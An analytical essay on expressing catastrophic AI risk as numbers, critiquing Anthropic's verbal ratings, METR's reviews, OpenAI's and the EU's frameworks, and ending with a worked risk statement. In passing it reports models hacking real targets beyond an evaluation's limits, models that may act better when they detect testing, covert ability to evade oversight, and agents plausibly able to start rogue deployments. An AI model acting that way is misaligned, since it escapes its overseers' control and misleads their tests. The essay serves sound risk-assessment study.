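In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would set the limits using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests AI models, and a separate regulator would enforce them. Firms and the public would be entitled to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

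Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. A developer profits from a release, while most of the people who could die in a resulting catastrophe have no say in the decision. Setting a limit also means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to give up for safety, and expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to settle those questions for the public.

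One weakness of dividing the work this way is that ministers may be reluctant to say how many deaths they would accept. The HSE avoided some of this difficulty by pointing to a risk that people already lived with at Canvey Island. Most AI catastrophes have no such precedent. Until ministers choose a figure, a developer can state its own limit and explain where it came from, so that a reviewer can at least see whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the results.

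### If the loss could be everything

Any limit on acceptable risk has to account for the possibility that AI destroys humanity. If that loss is infinite, as it appears to be to Feakins and colleagues, no system with any chance of causing it can meet a cap on expected deaths.

ALARP, which they recommend instead, runs into the same problem. If extinction is an infinite loss, the cost of a safeguard can never be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a developer would have to adopt every measure that reduced the chance of extinction, including not building the system. To know when it can stop adding safeguards, the developer has to put a finite value on the loss. Even if it counts only the 8 billion people now alive and values preventing each death at £2 million, removing a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction is worth £16 billion a year.

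Counting only present people makes the F-N line usable in principle. At 8 billion deaths, the line 0.01 ÷ N allows a frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year. No developer could support a claim that the frequency is that low, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the supporting argument would be far higher.

A better reply is to limit the probability of extinction directly, which avoids having to value the loss. Existing limits on individual risk already imply a maximum, without any assumptions about future generations. If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 would therefore put everyone on Earth above the British limit for a member of the public living near a nuclear plant.

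It gives only an outer limit, however. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1% over a century, and it is higher than the natural risk of extinction. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019, based on how long humans have survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. American nuclear regulators have a stricter safety goal, which is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death from other causes. The same rule, applied to the lower of these two limits on natural extinction risk, would limit the added risk from AI to about 1 in 87 million a year.

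## What AI developers' safety documents report

A developer has to estimate a probability to show that it meets a limit such as 1 in 87 million a year. In their published safety documents, Anthropic rates its catastrophic risks in words such as "very low" and OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their capabilities are, so neither company's main findings are probabilities.

### Anthropic's ratings in February 2026

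Anthropic manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Since February 2026, the policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and practices together instead of one model at a time. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

The first of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, gives its results in words.

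| Threat | The harm in question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them | A much higher chance of some later catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development | Upheaval in the balance of power, or catastrophic harm by AI systems | Very low |
| Small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Catastrophic harm | Very low but not negligible |
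| Better-funded groups make new kinds | Damage far beyond that of Covid-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report's summary doesn't define these words, and the policy's rules for Risk Reports don't prescribe a scale. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which reviews the next edition, from August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". The order of the ratings is also a little unclear. "Very low but not negligible" is presumably worse than plain "very low", which would imply that a "very low" risk is negligible, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Below the table, Anthropic describes all four risks as "low", although "low" is also one of the ratings.

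The ratings also lack a common unit of harm. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the numerical thresholds in laws like California's to separate compliance documents. The sabotage rating comes closest to a number. Anthropic gives a rise of 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the chance of a later catastrophe, and reasons that the expected harm from the sabotage would then be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe. This is correct, because if the catastrophe has probability p and causes harm H, raising p to 1.5 × p adds 0.5 × p × H. But to work out the risk, a reader would also need p and the chance that a model commits the sabotage. The same 50% rise adds 1 in 2 million to the probability of catastrophe if p is 1 in a million, and 1 in 20 if p is 1 in 10.

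It is also unclear whose risk the words describe. For each threat, Anthropic says it assesses both the "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" risk, which the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The summary table gives one rating per threat without saying which of the two it is. In the July 2026 version of the policy, "absolute risk" instead means the risk left over after Anthropic's own safeguards. The two meanings of "absolute risk" can give very different figures. If five similar companies each have a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of losing control of a model despite their safeguards, the risk across the industry is about 1 in 10,000.

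Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test subtracts expected harm from expected benefit, so it requires a numerical probability of harm. A verbal estimate such as "very low" is not enough, because many people would use it for probabilities that lead to opposite results. Suppose the company's work saves the equivalent of 10,000 lives a year. If it also carries a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 deaths a year and the work passes. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 deaths a year and the work fails.

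### Ten months of "very low"

Anthropic has described the risk from increasingly capable models in much the same words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. It again rated the risk very low for Claude Mythos Preview, a large step up in capability, but higher than for earlier models.

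The addition is honest, but readers still can't tell from the label whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. If the risk tripled three times in a row, it would be 27 times as high, and each new report could still describe it as very low but higher than before.

A verbal rating is also hard to proofread. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the document Anthropic publishes with new models) described the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the company's August Risk Report raised its rating for misalignment to "low". Someone who read only the summaries would have seen the rating fall from "low" to "very low" and then return to "low", although the first "low" was an error.

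Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's August report also retroactively raised its rating of the February risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same report disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without bioweapon filters over eleven months. That discovery seems a likely reason for the change. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its judgement in public, which few developers are obliged to do. But neither rating has a number attached, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the February estimate was too low by a factor of two or a thousand.

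### Misalignment as an expected harm

Unlike its predecessor, the August report names a measure of misalignment risk. It calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after allowing for safeguards, which is an expected loss in the terms used here. The report covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

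The analysts can't estimate that total directly, so they split it up. They set aside misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, arguing that the risk from it is low. They also argue that eight pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, cover the possibilities well enough. This leaves misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through one of the eight pathways. It can be of a kind already known to exist, or it can be unknown. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

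Expected harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The report then defends a series of claims about these factors, which amount to the following ratings.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
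| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, together with the harm | Low, together with the probability | Low |

Mowshowitz calls the formulas accounting identities, meaning that they are true by definition and useful only to someone who can measure the factors. That is a bit harsh, because splitting the total lets a reviewer see which evidence supports which factor, and the table shows that one factor has no rating. But the ratings can't be multiplied, so the split doesn't yield an expected harm.

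For known misalignment, if "high" means a 90% chance, one reader might reasonably take "low" harm to mean 10 deaths a year and a "low" unprevented share to mean 1%, while another might take them to mean 1,000 deaths a year and 20%.

First reader: 0.9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.09 deaths a year.

Second reader: 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 180 deaths a year.

Both readers accept every rating in the row, but their answers differ by a factor of 2,000. Experience gives some idea of the harm from known misalignment, but for pervasive misalignment the missing rating could matter more than the other two. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 and safeguards fail to prevent 30% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.3 deaths a year if the misalignment would kill 10,000 people and 30,000 deaths a year if it would kill a billion. The row with the lowest probability could easily account for most of the total expected harm.

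### When one claim supports the others

Even if the factors had numbers, multiplying them would be risky because they aren't independent. Much of the August report rests on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving signs. If the models do have these capabilities, the absence of evidence for severe misalignment is no longer reassuring, and monitoring is no longer likely to catch whatever does occur. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail along with the first.

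An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the models lack strong covert capabilities. If they lack them, severe misalignment has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and safeguards miss 1% of it. If they have them, the probability is 1 in 10, and safeguards miss 90%.

Correct: 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100.

An analyst who averages each factor first gets a probability of about 0.2% and a miss rate of about 1.9%:

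Averages multiplied: 0.00199 × 0.0189 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 27,000.

The second answer is too low by a factor of 24. The August report describes the dependence clearly, but a table of verbal ratings has no place to record it.

### Why the rating rose

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change from "very low" to "low" to recent cybersecurity incidents, while Anthropic says in the system card for its next models that the change reflects greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz describes one of these disclosures. Anthropic's models hacked real targets in three incidents during an evaluation that was not supposed to have open internet access, and the company found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs.

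More uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of expected harm, even if the most likely value stays the same. Suppose analysts put 99% weight on a yearly chance of 1 in a million and 1% on a chance of 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 91,000. If after the incidents they put 5% on the higher value, the mean becomes about 1 in 20,000, nearly five times as high.

It is less clear that Anthropic reasoned this way. The report states that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but raises the overall rating one step as a precaution. Readers can't tell how much of that step reflects a higher estimate and how much is a safety margin. Because the monitoring had missed real break-ins, the incidents bear most directly on one factor, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Raising that factor and recalculating the total would have been more informative than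 adjusting the total directly.

Mowshowitz also argues that the total risk was already at least "low" before any precaution. The report rates one part of that total, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is right if "low" means the same thing throughout, but without a defined scale readers can't tell whether it does. In the claim about engineered misalignment, it may just mean "small enough to set aside", as it seems to when the February report calls all four of its risks low.

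Mowshowitz would put the overall risk at "medium". His scale is no better defined than Anthropic's, so it's hard to say how far apart the two ratings are.

Besides the misalignment rating, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk from automated research, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Webull reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in the models.

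The report describes the situation on 15 July, and Anthropic published it on 14 August, the longest gap the policy permits. By then the company had released another model, Claude Opus 5. The policy requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. But the August rating covers only the models in the report, which gives no period over which "low" is supposed to hold.

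### What METR could and couldn't check

METR has reviewed two of these ratings with access to non-public material. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it worried that the model might behave better in an alignment assessment because it could tell it was being tested. The assessment had also missed some minor cases of misaligned behaviour.

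METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Five weeks without a catastrophe is almost worthless for estimating how often catastrophes happen, because it is compatible with a rate of up to about 30 a year. It is better read as some evidence against serious hidden abilities or bad intentions, since a model with either would probably have shown some smaller sign of them by then. This evidence is weaker for a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances.

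METR and Anthropic accept the same phrase, but they may not mean the same probability by it. Sherman Kent's colleagues also agreed on "serious possibility" while having different odds in mind. If METR meant 1 in 1,000 and Anthropic meant 1 in 100,000, the review would read the same.

The second review, from May, was mixed. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

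Small samples are a serious problem for a claim of this kind. If 20 employees answer a survey and none thinks the model could replace a researcher, the 95% upper bound on the share of all employees who think so is still about 14%. One missed "yes" among the 20 would raise that bound to about 22%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model supported that conclusion, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A reviewer's job is to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, so a safety case can fail even if its claim is true. METR's review shows how much an outsider can check without a number, since all these criticisms concern the argument. But METR couldn't say how much the better evidence lowered the risk.

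### "Plausibly" as a finding

METR has also published its own risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents they use internally. Its main conclusion is that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far.

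This is an important finding, and a developer's own staff might have been slower to announce it, but it is incomplete as a statement of risk. One reader may take "plausibly" to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance. Agents with the ability and motive to start a rogue deployment may never do so, and a minimal one would not in itself be a catastrophe. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, METR supplies the scenario but not its probability or its consequences. To calculate an expected loss, an analyst would need the chance that agents start such a deployment in a given year, the chance that it grows before anyone shuts it down, and the harm it would then do.

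If these are 10%, 1% and 10,000 deaths, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. If the first two are instead 50% and 10%, it is 500 deaths a year. Both sets of figures are consistent with METR's conclusion.

### Reasons for leaving out the numbers

Anthropic's most direct explanation for using a word instead of a number is in the August report's section on automated research, which Mowshowitz quotes. The section states that the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and that the company has no consensus on a specific likelihood. The probabilities are clearly difficult to assess, but a lack of consensus is a better reason to publish a range than a word. If half the staff think the chance is 1 in 100 and the other half think it is 1 in 10,000, readers would learn more from those two figures than from a rating everyone could accept.

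The scaling policy gives a related reason. Anthropic says the field is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so it prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In 2024 the company had already found that it couldn't confidently predict how much its models might improve between rounds of testing, so it relied on rough judgement and noted that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" later.

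METR is cautious for a different reason. It says its earlier research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from people about how AI affects their own work. A probability based on such answers could be precise but wrong, and if a developer publishes it, journalists may quote the figure without the doubts. A number can also become a target, as it might under a strict limit.

These drawbacks are real, but most of them also apply to words. Whoever chose "low" over "very low" must have had some idea of how likely a catastrophe was, and reviewers who see only the word cannot challenge that idea. A verbal rating also becomes a target if moving from one word to the next has consequences. The strongest argument for words is that the developer may have no defensible upper bound. In that case, "we cannot put an upper bound on this risk" would be clearer than "low", which sounds like an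 upper bound.

### Comparing one developer with another

Two developers can report the same probability of catastrophe but have different levels of risk. Suppose both define a catastrophe as a million deaths. The first estimates a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for all its models together and calls the risk "low". The second estimates 1 in 100,000 per model over six months, has ten models in use and calls the risk "very low". The second developer's total over a year is about 1 in 5,000, 20 times the first's, even though its rating is lower. Readers could work this out if both developers reported the probability, the period, and whether the estimate was per model or for all models together.

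OpenAI's documents are even harder to compare with Anthropic's, because they measure something else. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for each of several dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before release, a model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and one at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

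The severity is therefore quite precise and the probability is again in words, as it is in the American laws on catastrophic AI risk. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model could do without safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The same model could therefore be High on OpenAI's scale and very low on Anthropic's without contradiction. In the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, "high" was instead a level of risk, which OpenAI scored both before and after safeguards.

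Outsiders can test a capability level more easily than a rating of risk, but two models at the same level can carry very different risks if one is available to ten vetted laboratories and the other to hundreds of millions of people. The level also stays the same if the safeguards fail, and levels can't be added across models to give a total risk. OpenAI would have to connect capability levels to a probability of severe harm before it could write the full safety cases it aspires to in its September 2026 post on training.

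### What the European code accepts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the strictest general requirement for a risk estimate. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify.

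The Code lets developers give this estimate in numbers, words or both, so it doesn't require an exceedance curve or even a point on one, although its wording seems to. Its examples include a probability distribution, a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros, a score of "moderate", and a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Anthropic's "low, with substantial uncertainty" would probably satisfy the rule on format. The Code doesn't specify a unit or a time period either.

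Its rules on acceptance are more specific. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. The signatory must explain why staying within a given tier makes the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin for such things as tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around.

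For each model, the developer sends a report to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules. The report contains the risk estimates, a justification for accepting the risk and the conditions under which that justification would stop holding. These conditions are close to the scope of a safety case, and Anthropic's verbal ratings would be much easier to use if each came with such conditions. The public may see only a summary, so the AI Office could in principle receive better numbers than anyone else, but the Code doesn't guarantee this.

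### The documents side by side

The table compares the headline findings with the illustrative claim in Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sketch of a safety case. Only that claim includes a unit, a period and a probability, but its figures are invented.

| Document | Measure | Unit of harm | Period | Probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch | Chance of reaching a size of loss | 1,000 or more deaths | One year | Below 1 in 10 million | None given |
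| Anthropic, February 2026 | Verbal rating for each threat | "Catastrophic" harm, which varies by threat | None with the ratings | In words | In words, for one threat |
| Anthropic, August 2026, on misalignment | Expected harm, rated in words | Catastrophic harm, with no count | None with the rating | In words | One reason for the higher rating |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Whether agents could start a rogue deployment | One minimal rogue deployment | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | "Plausibly" | No range in the headline finding |
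| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability level | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Score, matrix or distribution | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | Required, but words are enough | A safety margin |

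## Writing and checking the risk statement

The risk statement is the page of a safety case where the developer states how large the risk is. A board should be able to use it to compare the system's risk with a limit, and a reviewer should be able to recalculate every figure on it. American officials have argued for twenty years about what such a page should contain, and AI developers can learn a good deal from their debate.

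### American guidance on describing risk

In January 2006 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed minimum standards for the risk assessments that federal agencies make public. Under its *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin*, an agency would begin by stating the technology or activity, the hazard, the people at risk and the events that the assessment covers. It would describe the risk in numbers whenever possible and give a range of plausible estimates. An assessment likely to influence an important decision would also need a central estimate, a test of how the result changes with the assumptions and, where feasible, a full distribution. The bulletin discouraged agencies from highlighting only the high end or only the low end of the range.

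The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Public Comment Regarding Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006) welcomed central estimates instead of worst cases. The Center for Effective Government's *Criticism of Draft Risk Assessment Bulletin May Delay Implementation* objected that many decisions depend on the risk to individuals in the worst case, and that the bulletin would neglect the most vulnerable people.

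The budget office had asked the National Academies to review its draft. The National Research Council's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2007) called the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and urged the office to withdraw it. One complaint was that the bulletin paid little attention to major failures of engineered systems, the closest analogue in its field to an AI catastrophe.

The reviewers also objected to vague words. The bulletin used "central" and "expected" as synonyms, but the National Academies' *Standards for Risk Assessment* points out that a central estimate could be a mean, a median or one of several other averages. For a system that harms nobody in 99 years out of 100, the median loss is zero, however many people die in the remaining year. The bulletin also left "plausible" undefined, so two agencies could give very different ranges for the same evidence. The reviewers asked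 whether "where feasible" would let an agency set a higher bar for studies whose results it disliked.

The reviewers concluded that no single summary figure suits every risk. That seems a good reason for a safety case to report several figures and define each one.

In September 2007 the budget office dropped the bulletin and instead issued a memorandum of general principles, *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays, 2007). Dudley and Hays kept the advice to give a range, because a single estimate can convey "a false sense of precision", and they wanted the depth of an analysis to match the importance of the decision. In a footnote they quote another Academies report's argument that even a full probability distribution is not enough, because it hides how much the result depends on each source of uncertainty.

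The White House's May 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* requires federal agencies to document how uncertainty carries through their models and to be open about how likely their scenarios are. Agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only if the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent. A developer who copied that rule carelessly could drop the scenario that contributes most to the expected loss.

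None of this guidance binds AI developers.

### A completed statement

Suppose analysts have found four ways a hypothetical AI model could cause additional deaths in a year. The probabilities below are means, and the last column gives the lowest and highest values the analysts could defend.

| Scenario | Deaths | Yearly probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a factory's controls | 5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 |
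| Attack on rail signals | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000 |
| Attack on a power grid in winter | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Release of an engineered pathogen | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The finished page has eight entries:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Deaths in one year from all copies of the model, with its current safeguards, beyond those expected if attackers had no help from AI. Valid for a year, or until the model, its tools or its safeguards change. |
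| Exceedance curve, with its band | 5 or more deaths: 1 in 90 (1 in 188 to 1 in 43). 60 or more: 1 in 908 (1 in 3,100 to 1 in 285). 2,000 or more: 1 in 9,900 (1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000). 1 million: 1 in 1 million (1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000). |
| Expected loss | 1.3 deaths a year (0.18 to 11), of which the pathogen accounts for 76%. Omitted scenarios would add to this. |
| Chance of more than 50 deaths | 0.0011 from the four scenarios, or 0.0016 with the allowance for omitted ones. |
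| Average loss beyond 50 deaths | About 1,140 deaths, for the four scenarios only. |
| Bounding scenario | A pathogen kills 1 million people. This assumes a single release and that doctors recognise the outbreak within three weeks. It is not a physical maximum. |
| Allowance for omitted scenarios | 0.0005 a year, added to the chance of more than 50 deaths. The analysts have no estimate of how many people these scenarios would kill. |
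| Inputs that matter most | For the expected loss, the probability of the pathogen release. For the chance of more than 50 deaths, the probability of the rail attack. |

### How to fill in each entry

The author should settle the scope before anyone calculates a result, so that nobody can choose the period or baseline to get the result they want. The scope also needs an expiry date. The Office of Management and Budget wanted agencies to disclose how fast their data and assumptions were changing, and AI models change faster than most things agencies assess.

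The author builds the curve from the scenario list, assuming that at most one scenario happens in a year, and adds up the lowest values to get the band's lower edge and the highest values to get its upper edge. This makes the band wide, because the upper edge assumes that all four estimates are too low at once, which is unlikely unless they share a cause. The National Academies warn that ignoring links between inputs can cause large errors in either direction, so the wide band is a sensible default until somebody has studied those links.

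A band can also be too narrow because it covers only the sources of uncertainty that are easy to calculate. The National Academies recall a 2002 review which found that the US Environmental Protection Agency's main analyses of the benefits of cleaner air allowed only for random sampling error in one relationship. A risk statement should therefore list the sources of uncertainty that its band includes.

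The four probabilities have to be means, with any safety margin kept separate. *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits* (Belzer, 2012) describes how margins can go unnoticed in the inputs. Some air pollution assessments assume that people spend 24 hours a day outdoors, when the average is under five, and many assume that they live at the same address for 70 years, when the average is 12. Together, these assumptions would overstate an average person's exposure about thirtyfold, and a reader who saw only the final figure would not know.

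The expected loss from the four scenarios is:

5 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.001 + 2,000 × 0.0001 + 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.31 deaths a year.

The page gives this as 1.3, because a third digit would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. It also gives the pathogen's share, so that a reader who doubts that scenario can see how much of the total depends on it. Without the pathogen, the expected loss would be 0.31.

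The chance of more than 50 deaths is the sum of three probabilities:

0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.001101, or about 1 in 908.

An author who uses a legal threshold has to count everything the law covers. The figure of 50 comes from California's SB 53, which also covers serious injuries and damage above $1 billion. If the factory sabotage seriously injured another 50 people, it would meet the threshold too. The chance of meeting it would then be about 1 in 90, ten times higher, with no change in the number of deaths.

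The average loss beyond 50 deaths comes from the same three scenarios:

(0.06 + 0.2 + 1) ÷ 0.001101 ≈ 1,140 deaths.

This average should be reported with the chance of more than 50 deaths, because the average can fall when a system becomes more dangerous. For example, it would drop to about 445 if the rail attack were three times as likely.

For the bounding scenario, the author names the assumptions that limit the death toll. The most important one here may be that doctors recognise the outbreak within three weeks. If a slower response meant 10 million deaths instead of 1 million, the expected loss would rise to 10.3, but the chance of more than 50 deaths would stay the same.

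The allowance for omitted scenarios is a judgement, and the author should explain where it comes from. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for dangers that nobody has foreseen, but a buffer needs a size. One guide is the developer's own record. If outside reviewers of its earlier safety cases kept finding scenarios that raised the chance of more than 50 deaths by nearly half, adding 0.0005 to 0.0011 is reasonable:

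0.0011 + 0.0005 = 0.0016, or about 1 in 625.

The allowance can't go into the expected loss in the same way, because nobody knows how many people the omitted scenarios would kill. They would add 0.03 deaths a year if each killed 60 people, and 500 if each killed a million. The page therefore gives the expected loss for the four known scenarios, with a warning that the true figure is higher.

To find the inputs that matter most, the author raises one probability at a time to the top of its range and recalculates.

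| Probability raised | Expected loss | Chance of more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 0.0011 |
| Factory sabotage, to 1 in 50 | 1.36 | 0.0011 |
| Rail attack, to 3 in 1,000 | 1.43 | 0.0031 |
| Grid attack, to 1 in 2,000 | 2.11 | 0.0015 |
| Pathogen release, to 1 in 100,000 | 10.3 | 0.0011 |

Making the pathogen release ten times as likely multiplies the expected loss by almost eight but raises the chance of more than 50 deaths by less than 1%. A developer who reported only that chance could miss a tenfold increase in the risk of a million deaths. A reviewer who has only one day should examine the pathogen estimate if the board decides by expected loss, and the rail estimate if the board sets a limit on the chance of more than 50 deaths.

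The page leaves out comparisons with everyday risks, which the Office of Management and Budget had wanted in every summary. The National Academies explain why such comparisons often fail, using the example of lightning, which by their figures kills about one American in a million in an average year. Golfers face a higher risk than people in nursing homes, and readers may have a poor sense of how likely lightning is to kill anyone. The comparison would be even worse for this model, because lightning kills far more than 1.3 people in an average year but will never kill a million.

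### When the evidence is thin

Some developers won't be able to defend all eight entries. The bulletin required an agency that departed from one of the standards for influential assessments to explain why in the assessment itself. This is a good rule for a safety case too, because a reader otherwise can't tell whether a figure was left out because the developer couldn't defend it or because it was inconvenient.

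The reviewers' worry about "where feasible" applies here too. A developer might say the evidence is too thin to estimate the risk only when the estimate would be high. It can guard against this by deciding in advance what counts as too thin. For example, it could commit to giving no central estimate if its experts' figures differ by more than a factor of 1,000.

| Entry | If the evidence is thin | What to state instead |
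|---|---|---|
| Scope | Keep | – |
| Exceedance curve | Drop the central curve | Upper and lower bounds at two or three sizes of loss |
| Expected loss | Drop the total | The expected loss from the scenarios with evidence, and how much each extra chance of the others would add |
| Chance of exceeding the chosen size | Drop the central estimate | An upper bound, or a plain admission that nobody can defend one |
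| Average loss beyond that size | Drop first | The death toll in each scenario beyond that size |
| Bounding scenario | Keep | If it has no defensible probability, say so |
| Allowance for omitted scenarios | Drop the figure | The allowance at which the decision would change |
| Inputs that matter most | Keep | A ranking in words if the effects can't be calculated |

If nobody could defend a probability for the pathogen release, the author could report an expected loss of 0.31 deaths a year from the other three scenarios, and state that every 1 in a million chance of the release would add one expected death a year. A board can use this to make a decision without the author having to invent a probability.

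The developer can handle the allowance in much the same way. If the acceptance limit were a 1 in 500 chance of more than 50 deaths, the known scenarios would account for 0.0011 of the permitted 0.002. The developer could then state that the model meets the limit only if the omitted scenarios add less than 0.0009, and reviewers could debate whether that is likely.

If a developer can't defend even an upper bound on the chance of exceeding the chosen size, no other entry in the risk statement makes up for the gap, and the safety case needs a different kind of argument.

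### Objections to publishing numbers

Developers can game a published number by adjusting the estimates behind it. In this example, the easiest estimate to adjust is the death toll of the rail attack. Lowering it from 60 to 50, a change well within any honest margin of error, would cut the chance of more than 50 deaths from 0.0011 to 0.0001, while the expected loss would only fall from 1.31 to 1.30. The change would make it easier to meet a limit on the chance of more than 50 deaths, but a reader with the whole curve would notice that it drops sharply just where the limit applies.

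The National Research Council warned that assessments are easier to manipulate towards a chosen result when there are no clear default assumptions or criteria for departing from them. This suggests that the main problem is discretion, and a rating such as "low" leaves the developer far more of it than a number does. Fixing the threshold, the time period and the rule for combining expert estimates in advance removes some of that discretion but not all of it, so an independent reviewer should re-estimate any input that puts a scenario just below a limit.

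Another worry is that people take numbers too literally. In 1969, two years after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, NASA began to develop numerical safety goals, but it never adopted them. According to the National Academies, the reason given at the time was that managers treat numbers as "absolute judgments" despite every warning. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, another reason came to light. NASA's first estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure had been so high that publishing them would have threatened the whole space programme. The worry about managers may still have been sincere. NASA's rules now require risk estimates to include their uncertainty, which is a better remedy than withholding them.

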